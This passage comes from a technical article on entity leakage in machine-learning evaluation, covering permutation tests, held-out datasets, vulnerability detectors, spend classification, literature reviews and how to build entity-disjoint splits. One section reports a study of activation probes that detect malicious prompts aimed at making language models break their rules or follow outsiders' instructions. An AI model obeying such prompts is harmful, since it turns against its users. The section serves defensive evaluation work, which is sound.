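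Researchers need to repeat their whole analysis for every shuffle, including any choice between models. Alve simulated data for 40 people with no real effect and selected the best of eight candidate models. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, shuffling labels only for the winning model gave false positives in 24% of the simulations, compared with 4% when every shuffle included the selection. Choosing the best of eight models raises the score even when there is no effect, so the null distribution has to include that increase.

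### When labels are not exchangeable

All these p-values depend on exchangeability, which means that every assignment of the labels to the entities was equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. The assumption fails if labels follow some larger grouping.

Suppose one clinic supplied most of the patients in a study, another supplied most of the healthy people, and each clinic's microphones leave a trace in the recordings. A classifier trained on the true labels can score well by recognising the clinic, even on new people. Shuffling labels across the whole study breaks the link between clinic and diagnosis, so the shuffled scores are lower, which wrongly suggests that the classifier detects the disease. Age can cause the same error, so the mPower analysis compared people of the same ages.

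Alve recommends shuffling labels only within known groups, such as clinics or families. In the clinic example, every shuffle would preserve the number of patients at each clinic, so the classifier would have to score higher than it could by recognising the clinic. If one clinic had supplied all the patients and the other all the healthy people, shuffling within each clinic would change nothing, and the data could not separate the two explanations.

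In a public dataset of wrist movements that Alve analysed, a depression classifier had an AUC of 0.928 across 55 people (p = 0.005). Some of the patients were in hospital, which could affect how they move. The result remained significant when Alve excluded them and repeated the shuffle test on the others (p = 0.009), so hospital stays alone don't explain it.

Phishing pages are harder to test because the groups are often unknown. If several web domains use the same phishing kit, a classifier can recognise the kit instead of the domain. Shuffling labels between domains gives sites built from one kit conflicting labels, so recognising the kit no longer helps. The shuffled scores will then be too low, and a classifier that only recognises kits will appear to have learned what phishing looks like. Shuffling within a kit doesn't help, because all its sites are phishing sites. The researcher would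 have to treat each kit as one entity and shuffle labels between kits, which requires knowing which sites share a kit.

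## Tests on new sources and in a deployed system

Holding out patients or publishers changes which entities a classifier is tested on, but almost nothing else. The same people still collected the test records, over the same period and with the same labelling rules. Data from another source can differ in all these respects at once. For example, another team's phishing pages may date from a later year and include scam shops that the original team would have labelled legitimate. A low score on such data is good evidence that the classifier will do badly under similar conditions, but weak evidence that entity leakage inflated its earlier score.

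### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers who combine several public datasets can treat each one as a single large entity. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train a classifier on all the datasets except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin (2026) used this method in *When Benchmarks Lie* to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are intended to make a language model produce harmful content, break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions.

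The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The harmless ones include ordinary emails and general questions. The main classifier is a probe, a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained probes on four language models and calculated their AUC under both kinds of test.

| Language model | Random five-fold cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
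|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation makes the four probes look equally good, although the two on Qwen models are clearly worse on new datasets. Both columns cover the same prompts, so harder test prompts can't explain the drop. Fomin calculated the AUC by pooling the outputs of 17 probes trained on different data, which may explain part of it. The best threshold varied widely between these probes, so their outputs are not on quite the same scale, and pooling them can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks prompts well. This variation would also be a problem in deployment, because developers have to choose a threshold before they see the new data.

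Six of the datasets have an official test set, which shows how accurate the Llama probe is after training on other prompts from the same dataset. Its accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, although the two figures for each dataset come from different samples. On Enron, a collection of ordinary company emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so false alarms rose from fewer than one email in 100 to about one in six.

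The Enron result may understate how well a deployed probe would perform. Two of the other datasets contain emails with malicious instructions. With Enron left out, most of the emails in the training data are probably malicious, so the probe could learn to treat the email format as suspicious. A developer could avoid this by adding any large collection of ordinary emails to the training data.

### Is dataset identity the shortcut?

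Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. Based on the published counts, a program given only the name of a prompt's dataset could answer with that dataset's most common label and be right about 90% of the time. The datasets are also easy to recognise. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero.

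Label lookup can't explain the whole gap. In the jayavibhav dataset, half the prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label. Accuracy there still fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. Across five datasets with mixed labels, the average gap was 12.5 points. A probe trained on part of such a dataset can still learn entity-specific patterns. It can also learn the collector's criteria for what counts as malicious, which isn't a form of recognition.

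Fomin also looked for individual features that depend on one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A retention near 1 means a feature's weight hardly depends on any one dataset, and a negative value means leaving out one of the datasets reverses the feature's effect. Of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.001, apparently because other features supplied the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

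Removing dataset identity from the activations did not help either. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets, accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions made no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to detect malicious prompts. Adversarial training gained 0.4 points, with unstable results, and the best of the seven remedies gained 0.7. Dataset identity could account for much of the probes' near-perfect cross-validation score, but these experiments don't show how much it actually contributes.

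Leaving out one dataset can also be too lenient a test, because similar datasets may remain in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe detected 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left out one of the two at a time, but only 44.6% when he left out both. Exact copies shared between the harmless datasets also make up 10.5% of the benchmark. When he leaves out one dataset, the copies in the others stay in the training data, although he writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leakage. The scores on harmless prompts may therefore still be slightly too high.

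### Vulnerable code: early results

Vulnerability detectors predict whether a function, a named block of code, contains a security flaw. Their scores have repeatedly fallen sharply on new data. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, found that up to 68.6% of the records in common datasets were duplicates after preprocessing steps such as replacing variable names with standard ones. They tested four published detectors on code from real projects, including the Chromium browser. On average, F1 was 73% lower than the published figures, and still 54% lower after they retrained the detectors on the new data.

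The retrained detectors used a random split, so their training data included other functions from the same projects as the test data. Unfamiliar projects therefore can't explain why their scores were 54% lower. The real code was probably harder to classify, and it contained far fewer duplicates.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, a widely used dataset, were exact copies of training functions, as were 18.9% in another dataset. They built a dataset without such copies, PrimeVul. They trained on older code changes and tested on newer ones, and kept all functions from one change on the same side of the split, because developers often fix the same flaw in several functions together.

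StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. That trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, and 18.1% after retraining on PrimeVul. Retraining recovered 15 of the 65 points lost. Unfamiliarity with the new source can't explain the other 50, because the retrained model's training and test data came from the same collection.

Different labels are a likely reason. BigVul labels every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but Ding and colleagues cite a manual check that found only 25% of these functions were vulnerable. They put the figure at 86% and 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods. A model that scores well on BigVul may therefore have learned to predict which functions a security fix changes rather than which functions are vulnerable.

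### How much class balance changes F1

Vulnerable functions are rare in real code, and F1 falls as they become rarer, even if the detector works just as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, tested one detector on mixtures with different proportions of safe functions. The detector's F1 was 0.504 with two safe functions for every vulnerable one and 0.194 with 16, even though the share of vulnerable functions it found rose from 55% to 67%.

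This effect accounts for part of a large drop in performance reported in 2024. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on all the functions in ten software projects instead of only those in files that a security fix had changed. The F1 of one detector, LineVul, fell from 90% on BigVul to 2% on the new test set. About 6% of the functions in BigVul are labelled vulnerable, compared with 0.12% in the new set.

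On BigVul, LineVul had a precision of 96% and a recall of 84%, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.2% on safe functions. If its recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 46% in the new test, because safe functions are much more common there. The rest of the fall came from worse classification, since LineVul flagged about 11% of the safe functions in the new test.

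LineVul's recall in the new test was 90%, but this may be too high because the vulnerable test functions came from BigVul, and LineVul had probably trained on many of them. The reported AUC of 58% is also doubtful. A detector that finds 90% of vulnerable functions while flagging 11% of safe ones must have an AUC of at least 80%, because its detection rate can't fall as the threshold is lowered.

### New repositories and later vulnerabilities

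Li and colleagues held out whole repositories, each containing one project's code, to test a vulnerability detector. The detector is a language model that can look up related code before it answers. They trained it on PrimeVul functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy was 63.3% on new PrimeVul repositories and 57.0% on a second collection, TitanVul, from which they removed every repository that also occurs in their PrimeVul data.

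Before the final stage of training, the detector scored 54.5% on the new PrimeVul repositories and 55.4% on TitanVul, so TitanVul was harder only for the final version. The PrimeVul test set has only about 112 of 1,122 functions, so the six-point difference could easily be chance. Li and colleagues don't report a score on a random split, so their results don't show how much familiar repositories would have helped.

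In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) tested two detectors, LineVul and ReVeal, on vulnerabilities disclosed after the detectors' training data was collected. Their test set, VentiVul, covers 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onwards. It contains 13,326 functions, about 2% of them vulnerable. The researchers trained each detector separately on each of four older datasets, and the eight F1 scores ranged from 3.5% to 8.7%, compared with 3.9% for flagging every function as vulnerable.

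The vulnerabilities were new, but some detectors had been trained on BigVul, which also contains code from Linux and Chromium. This overlap did not guarantee success. After training on BigVul, LineVul flagged at least one affected function for 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities, but for none of the Linux ones.

The detectors also had to distinguish each vulnerable function from its repaired version. The best detector labelled both versions correctly in 5.3% of pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each function would succeed in 25%. The two versions are usually almost identical, so a detector tends to give them the same label.

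Some of the low scores may reflect missing information, because LineVul and ReVeal take only one function at a time as input. Li and colleagues used a language model to assess 138 vulnerable functions, and it labelled 99 of them as impossible to classify correctly without evidence from elsewhere in the program. Lu and Lagaisse gave single functions to four off-the-shelf language models, two of them specialised in code, without training them on any of the datasets. These models' F1 scores also stayed below 9%. They were fairly small and released before May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models that can search a whole program.

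### Purchase records under four splits

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* uses several splits of the same purchase data. In the random split, about 61% of test rows repeat a training text. Other splits keep identical texts on the same side, test on later periods, or hold out whole suppliers. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the most detailed level of product codes.

| Data and classifier | Random split | New texts | Later periods | New suppliers |
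|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| California, most similar text | 43.0 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| California, DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Washington, naive Bayes | 78.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Washington, most similar text | 87.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Washington, DistilBERT | 87.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

Holding out suppliers is a harder test than holding out texts in California, but an easier one in Washington. In both states, more than 40% of the rows from new suppliers repeat a text from training, because different suppliers sell the same things. In Washington, where descriptions are full product titles, DistilBERT classifies 92.9% of these repeats correctly, compared with 92.5% of the repeats under a random split. In California, where descriptions are short and vague, its accuracy on repeats falls from 54.0% under a random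 split to 45.5% with new suppliers. Its accuracy on new texts also falls, from 29.6% to 22.4%, perhaps because new suppliers sell different kinds of goods.

The split by time also leaves many familiar texts in the test data, about 52% of rows in California and 27% in Washington. This suits a system that will keep serving the same buyers, who will go on ordering the same items.

### When a new source agrees with held-out entities

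A test on a new source should give about the same score as an entity-disjoint split if only the entities are new. Of these tests, the move from PrimeVul to TitanVul comes closest to changing only the entities, because both collections pair vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and so have the same class balance.

| Test | Entities | Labelling rules | Class balance of test data | Period |
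|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, one dataset left out | New datasets, some with close relatives in training | Differ between datasets | Same overall, but often a single class per dataset | Not controlled |
| StarCoder2, from BigVul to PrimeVul | Not held out by project | Stricter | From about 6% to 3% vulnerable | Mostly later |
| Older detectors on VentiVul | Repositories partly familiar | Different | About 2% vulnerable | Later |
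| Detector of Li and colleagues, from PrimeVul to TitanVul | New repositories | Similar | Same | Not controlled |
| Purchases, new suppliers | New suppliers, many familiar items | Same | May shift | Same |

Scores usually fall further on a new source when it also has different labelling rules, rarer positives or harder material, as with the waste photographs from Dhaka. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that their cross-dataset tests combine several such changes and that they cannot isolate the effect of any one. In those tests, LineVul's F1 fell from 91% within BigVul to between 0 and 13% on three other datasets.

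Researchers can separate the effects of some of these changes after the test. Comparing recall and false-alarm rates instead of F1 removes most of the effect of class balance, as in the LineVul calculation. Retraining on part of the new source shows how much of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliarity with it, as with StarCoder2. Neither method separates the effect of new entities from that of new labelling rules, because a classifier trained on the new source learns both.

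A test on a new source can also be less strict than an entity-disjoint split if the source shares entities with the training data. Datasets with different names or publishers can still overlap in this way, as the copied prompts and the reused BigVul functions show.

### What the evaluation changed in a deployed product

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* also reports on SpendSide, a commercial product that assigns purchases to categories. The study's author founded the company that makes it. Three organisations with a combined 920,927 purchase lines were trying it out.

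SpendSide originally classified purchases from their text alone. The evaluation showed how poorly this works for unfamiliar items, so the product now first looks for a code that the organisation has already given to the same item, or for an entry in the organisation's parts list. It uses the model only if it finds neither. The share of lines with a code rose from about half to between 98.3% and 99.3%, mostly because of these lookups. This share measures coverage, not accuracy. The product deliberately leaves about 12,000 lines without a code because the available evidence doesn't show which code is right.

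Repeated purchases inflate a random-split score, but they are useful here because an organisation that buys an item again usually wants the same code for it, which a lookup can supply. The model then receives only the items that lookup can't handle, so its accuracy on all purchases doesn't show how well it will do on those.

In one month, human reviewers considered 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 (32.4%, with a 95% interval of 29.7% to 35.2%). On the California data, naive Bayes was right on 31.9% of the texts that were new under a random split, and a method that finds the training text closest in meaning was right on 34.8%. Naive Bayes scored 40.8% when identical texts were kept together, which would have overestimated the reviewers' acceptance rate. The items left over after SpendSide's lookups are probably mostly rare, like the texts that are new under a random split.

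The close agreement must be partly luck. The three organisations use their own categories, not the 13,399 codes in the California data, and a reviewer's acceptance is not the same as a match with a recorded code. Acceptance rates also differed by about nine points between the organisations, with one below both predictions and another above both. The predictions also depended on using the California data, chosen because its descriptions resemble those in the product. The Washington data would have predicted 69.4% or 76.6%.

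## Surveys of published studies

Experiments can show how much overlap adds to a score. To find out how many published scores it affects, several teams have read large numbers of papers and recorded how each one split its data.

### Reviews of medical studies

Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that use phones or wearable sensors to predict a patient's condition. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards with "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title, and "cross-validation" and a medical term such as "diagnosis" in the text. The search returned 369 papers. They screened the first 200, read 87 in full and kept 62. They excluded studies of models meant for a single patient, because having that patient in both the training and test data would be harmless.

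One survey of 62 papers counted a split as random if the paper described it that way, if it used more folds than there were people, or if the same person's identifier appeared in both training and test data. By these rules, 28 papers (45%) used a random split and 34 split the data by person. The two groups had similar median citation counts, 9 and 10.5.

The 45% excludes papers whose split Saeb and colleagues could not determine. They don't say how many, but they excluded 25 of the 87 papers they read in full, for this and other reasons. If all 25 had used random splits, the share would be 61%.

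More recent reviews differ widely in how much leakage they found. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers that earlier reviews had collected. In 41 of them, segments of the same person's EEG were in both the training and test data, and 13 more didn't describe the split clearly enough to tell. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, narrowed 2,368 search results to 44 studies. They rated six at high risk of leakage and 11 at moderate risk, usually because the description was unclear. Their high-risk group can include studies with no held-out test data, so some of the six may not have entity leakage.

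Two reviews from 2026 give the most extreme figures. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies at low risk. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting their data by patient.

| Review | Papers | Fault found | Fault found or not ruled out |
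|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | 62 | 45% | At most 61%, counting the 25 excluded papers |
| Racz and Csukly | 95 | 43% | 57% |
| Young and colleagues | 44 | 14% | 39% |
| *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* | 16 | No count | 75% |
| *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* | 91 | No count | 7% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers chose and judged papers. Young and colleagues accepted only studies that described their data handling in enough detail to assess, which probably excluded some of the worst. The 7% for neuroimaging relies on the papers' descriptions of their splits, and a paper can describe a sound split that its code doesn't carry out. Papers can also omit such details. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* cut brain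 scans into slices or patches, but few of those using neural networks on these pieces said whether they had kept each person's pieces on the same side of the split.

Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. Practice may well have improved, but the 2016–2019 figure is based on only three studies, two of which were high-risk.

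### Counting affected papers across fields

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, combines the results of many such reviews. It lists 20 papers from 17 fields that report errors in a total of 329 other studies. The version published in 2023 lists 22 papers and 294 affected studies. By May 2024, their online list of the same name (Princeton University) had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

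The drop from 329 to 294 seems to come from stricter counting. The preprint counts all 30 studies in a security review and all 62 in a radiology review as affected, whereas the 2024 list counts 22 and 16.

These totals cover all eight of their types of leakage. Entity leakage belongs to the type they call nonindependence between training and test samples, and they describe having the same people or units in both as its extreme but common form. On the 2024 list, 11 of the 41 entries list nonindependence. Those 11 entries cover 296 affected studies, but 156 of these come from one review of legal research that also reported two other faults. The eight entries that list only nonindependence cover 108 studies. That is the list's safest count of entity leakage, although it may include studies whose training and test records were merely related, such as proteins from the same family.

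These totals cannot give a rate for science as a whole, because 21 of the 41 entries give the number of affected studies but not the number the reviewers examined. Among the entries that give both numbers and name only nonindependence, the share of affected studies ranges from 18 of 122 neuroimaging studies to all 17 studies of satellite images.

The fields aren't a random sample either, because researchers are more likely to review a field in which they already suspect a problem, and seven of the entries each concern a single faulty study. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an essay about the list, suggests that most of the fields are medical because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work. A field may be missing from the list only because nobody has checked it.

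Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound. Different fields use different names for the same fault, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The total is fairly called a lower bound on the number of affected studies, but the rates in the reviewed fields are not necessarily a lower bound for science in general, since those fields may be worse than average.

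### Security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences and chosen to cover a range of topics. Two reviewers assessed each paper. They found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%, and spurious correlations present in 20%.

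None of these is a rate of entity leakage. Data snooping, which sounds closest, mainly covers using the test data during development, ignoring the order of events, or cleaning the data with information that would be unavailable in practice. Shared sources can appear under the other two headings. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one range of IP addresses, a detector may learn to recognise the range instead of the attacks. Arp and colleagues count this as a spurious correlation.

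They also tested the effect of mixing sources on detectors of malicious Android apps. In one dataset, the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from two Chinese app markets. In the other, all apps came from Google Play. The detector DREBIN found 96.4% of the malicious apps in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned to recognise the market. The malicious apps that get into Google Play may also be harder to detect, which could explain some of the drop.

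*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem of a hand-picked sample. It assesses all 72 papers they found on language models and security at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine faults, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults present. "Data leakage" was among the faults that affected more than a fifth of the papers.

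Evertz and colleagues use "leakage" to mean test data that a language model may already have seen in training. Developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on, so the reviewers marked leakage as "likely present" when they couldn't prove it, for example when the test data was online before the model's training ended. Their survey is a good guide to how common that problem is in the literature they reviewed, but it doesn't measure how often training and test data share servers, apps or software projects.

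### Benchmarks that pass the fault on

Researchers often use a public benchmark's official split, so one faulty split can affect many papers. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series (sequences of measurements, such as a heart recording). AI agents traced each dataset to its original study and checked one another's findings, and the researchers settled the disputed cases.

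| Relation between training and test data | Datasets |
|---|---|
| At least one identical series in both | 17 |
| No identical series, but a shared source | 24 |
| Too little information to tell | 65 |
| Relevant sources kept separate | 7 |
| Different periods of the same process | 7 |
| Artificially generated data | 8 |

The test set therefore depends on the training set in at least 41 datasets, or 32%. If all the unclear cases were faulty too, the share would be 83%. Some of the 17 datasets with identical series also have shared sources, as the other 24 do. Two of these 17 consist of measurements from the same two freezers in one house.

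#### New subjects and known subjects

What counts as a shared source depends on the task. If a classifier has to recognise a class, such as a hand movement, in new people, the test set must contain people who are not in the training data. If it has to re-identify a known person, that person must be in the training data, and the test set must contain a new recording of them.

Two of the archive's datasets use recordings of the same five people gripping objects, and each breaks one of these rules. In the first, the task is to name the type of grip, but all five people are in both the training and test data. In the second, the task is to name the person, so this overlap is necessary, and the entity to hold out is the recording session. But each person was recorded in only one session, and the split puts parts of it in both the training and test data. A classifier could then recognise something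 peculiar to the session, such as the exact position of the sensors, which would not help when the person returns another day.

In 14 of the datasets, the label is the identity of whatever produced the recording. In one, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs a recording of airway pressure came from, although the original researchers wanted to detect bleeding. A method can therefore raise its average score on the archive by recognising individuals well, the same ability that inflates scores when there is entity leakage.

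Some of the verdicts also depend on assumptions about how the classifier will be used. Two gesture datasets contain movements by the same four people. In one, the training data come from their first session and the test data from their second. In the other, the training data come from two of the people and the test data from the other two. Swelam and colleagues fault the first split because they assume that the classifier will be used on new people, but that split would be the better test for a watch that learns its owner's gestures.

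### Why a count doesn't give the size of the inflation

In all three reviews that compare scores, papers with leakage report better results. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, Saeb and colleagues found a median error of 5.6% in those with random splits and 13.0% in those that held out people. Racz and Csukly found median accuracies of 97% with leakage and 86% without, though their leakage group also includes papers that chose features using the test data. Young and colleagues found mean accuracies of 97.1% in high-risk studies, 91.3% in moderate-risk ones and 78.5% in low-risk ones.

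Such differences do not measure inflation, because the papers also differ in their patients, data and tasks. For example, telling severely ill people from healthy ones is easier than detecting early disease, and one group of papers may include more of the easier tasks. Reviewers may also accept a modest score more readily from a paper with a strict test.

Papers that try both splits on the same data avoid most of this problem. Racz and Csukly found six such papers among their 95. On average, accuracy in those six fell from 99.0% under a random split to 88.1% on new people, about the same difference as between the medians. This supports the idea that leakage explains much of the difference in this field, but an average from six papers can't be used to correct other papers' scores. In a 2021 brain-scan experiment by Yagis and colleagues, which Young and colleagues cite, the drop was much larger,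 from 94% to 66%.

Racz and Csukly's own experiments also show how much the drop varies. They trained three kinds of model on three EEG collections under both splits. The table gives the loss of accuracy on new people, in percentage points.

| Model | 84 adolescents | 28 adults | 77 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained image network | 4.0 | 28.3 | 12.8 |
| Decision trees | 13.2 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
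| Pretrained EEG model | 13.0 | 25.2 | 29.4 |

The image network lost 4 points on one collection, which could be chance, and seven times as much on another. All three models lost at least 25 points on the collection of 28 adults, which is also the most popular, used in 43 of the 95 papers. Because those 43 papers draw on the same 28 people, they are far from independent evidence about schizophrenia detection in general.

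Extensive overlap can have little effect on a classifier's score. In PowerCons, a UCR dataset of electricity use, 37% of the test series are identical to a training series, the highest share in the archive. MiniRocket, a fast time-series classifier, is 99.1% accurate on the other test series, so the copies can hardly improve its score. But in Crop, a dataset of satellite measurements where only 16% of the test series are copies, MiniRocket is 99.2% accurate on the copies and 72.2% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 4 points higher than its accuracy on the rest.

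Copies can also lower a score. In ElectricDevices, some identical series have conflicting labels, and MiniRocket correctly classifies 36.5% of the copied test series and 75.2% of the others. In nine of the 17 datasets with copies, fewer than 1% of the test series are copied, too few to change the score much. Swelam and colleagues didn't measure how much shared sources inflate scores in the other 24 datasets.

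## How to build and report an entity-disjoint test

The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, shows how to make a random split with a single function call. An entity-disjoint split takes hardly any more code, but it also needs a group label for every record. Deciding what the groups should be is most of the work, because records usually have several things in common.

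Suppose a researcher has 20 pages from each of 200 web domains, and 100 of the domains are phishing sites. Criminals built the phishing sites from 25 kits, four sites per kit, and put five sites on each of 20 servers. No two sites on the same server use the same kit.

### State the use and list the entities

Before looking at any scores, the researcher should write down what will be new when the classifier is in use. A browser extension that warns about phishing has to work on domains that nobody has reported yet, though many of those sites will run phishing kits already in circulation. The main score should therefore come from new domains. A score on new kits is also useful because it shows how the extension might do on the day a new kit appears.

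The next step is to list everything that several records could share, such as the web domain, the server, the kit and the day of collection. The list should include entities that the data don't record, because a classifier may recognise those too. PhreshPhish, for example, contains each page's address and HTML but no hosting information such as IP addresses, so its users can group pages by web domain but not by server. Published splits rarely help, as Dalton and colleagues found that most public phishing datasets had no standard test set and the rest were split at random.

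An entity may need a more precise definition even when the dataset records it. On hosting services such as Vercel and Blogspot, for example, each customer's subdomain is usually a better unit than the whole domain.

### Measure the overlap at several levels

For each entity on the list, the researcher can count how many test records share it with a training record. The earlier formula, q = 1 − t^(m−1), predicts this proportion if m is the number of sites per kit or server. With a fifth of the web domains in the test set and four sites per kit, a phishing test site has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of sharing its kit with a training site. The table gives the expected overlap for phishing test pages.

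| Split | Same web domain in training | Same kit in training | Same server in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| By web domain | 0% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| By kit | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

A split that is flawless at the level of web domains thus leaves nearly every kit familiar.

Identifiers can also be wrong, so the audit should compare the content of the records too. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, a content comparison showed that 31.4% of the test rows were renamed training problems. These rows hardly changed the score, but only a check could establish that, and the score without them is safer to report.

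*CyberCane* reports a more damaging case. An earlier version of the study split its emails at random, although each email exists in four versions, so 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails had another version in the training data. The detector's recall was 99.7% on those emails and 82.1% on the other 89. Only the second figure measures how well the detector handles new emails, and it is rough because it rests on so few.

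The same audit found overlap between collections with different names. On average, about 602 of the 900 phishing emails in a test set belonged to a family with a near copy in the training part of two older email collections. Before training on one collection and testing on another, the researchers removed every test group with a member that closely resembled a training email.

### Choose what to group by

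Entities are worth holding out if the classifier will encounter new ones in use and recognising them helps predict the label. You can check the second condition by training a decision tree on a single identifier, as in the network-traffic experiments.

The choice of which entity to hold out can decide the result. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* tests classifiers that predict whether an enzyme acts on a particular molecule. One of them, FusionESP, had an AUC of 0.968 on new enzymes and 0.724 on new molecules. When these also had to be unlike those in training, its AUC was 0.912 for enzymes and only 0.550 for molecules, and the second score is hardly better than guessing. Someone who held out only enzymes would think the task nearly solved, which would be a fair conclusion for a laboratory that tries new enzymes on familiar molecules, but not for one that tries new molecules.

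A test can also hold out too much. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, warn that a test on dissimilar records is too pessimistic if the records in actual use will resemble the training data. A test of the browser extension on new kits alone would be too pessimistic.

The researcher can probably let the training and test sets share servers. The extension reads only a page's address and code, which may reveal little about the server. If a classifier trained to predict the server from these features does no better than guessing, the shared servers are harmless.

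### Join records that share any of several entities

Sometimes a test has to hold out several kinds of entity at once. The six pages below show how to form the groups.

| Page | Web domain | Server | Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | S1 | K1 |
| 2 | A | S1 | K1 |
| 3 | B | S2 | K1 |
| 4 | C | S2 | K2 |
| 5 | D | S3 | unknown |
| 6 | E | S4 | unknown |

The usual algorithm is union-find. Each page starts in its own group, as that group's representative. For each pair of pages that share a value, the program looks up the two representatives and, if they differ, merges the groups under one of them. Web domain A joins pages 1 and 2, kit K1 adds page 3, and server S2 adds page 4. Pages 1 and 4 end up together although they share no value, because page 3 connects them. In graph terms, the groups are connected components.

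A missing value must not count as a shared one. Otherwise the program would join pages 5 and 6 because both kits are "unknown", and in a real dataset it would join thousands of unrelated pages for the same reason.

*CyberCane* used union-find to group exact duplicates, near duplicates and the four versions of each email. Its 12,300 emails formed 2,699 groups, 376 fewer than the 3,075 original emails, so some originals must have been near copies of one another.

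#### One giant group

Chains like the one from page 1 to page 4 can grow until they connect almost everything. In the larger example, each kit is on four servers and each server holds sites from five kits. Grouping by both kit and server would almost certainly put all 100 phishing sites in one group, and then no split could put phishing pages in both the training and test data.

The simplest remedy is to drop the least important link, here the server. If both links matter, the researcher can run two tests, one with new kits and one with new servers, and report both scores.

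A third option is to cut the giant group and delete records along the cut. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph in which lines connect similar records. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities with many lines inside them and few between them. The program assigns each whole community to training or test, then deletes every training record that still has a line to a test record. In the paper's experiment, about 8,870 of 11,059 records remained on average, a loss of about a fifth, although Lavertu and colleagues describe the loss as small.

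### Cluster by similarity when the entities are hidden

Researchers seldom know which kit produced a page, but pages from one kit tend to have similar code. TF-IDF, a common way to compare texts, turns each text into a list of word or character counts and gives rare terms more weight. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common.

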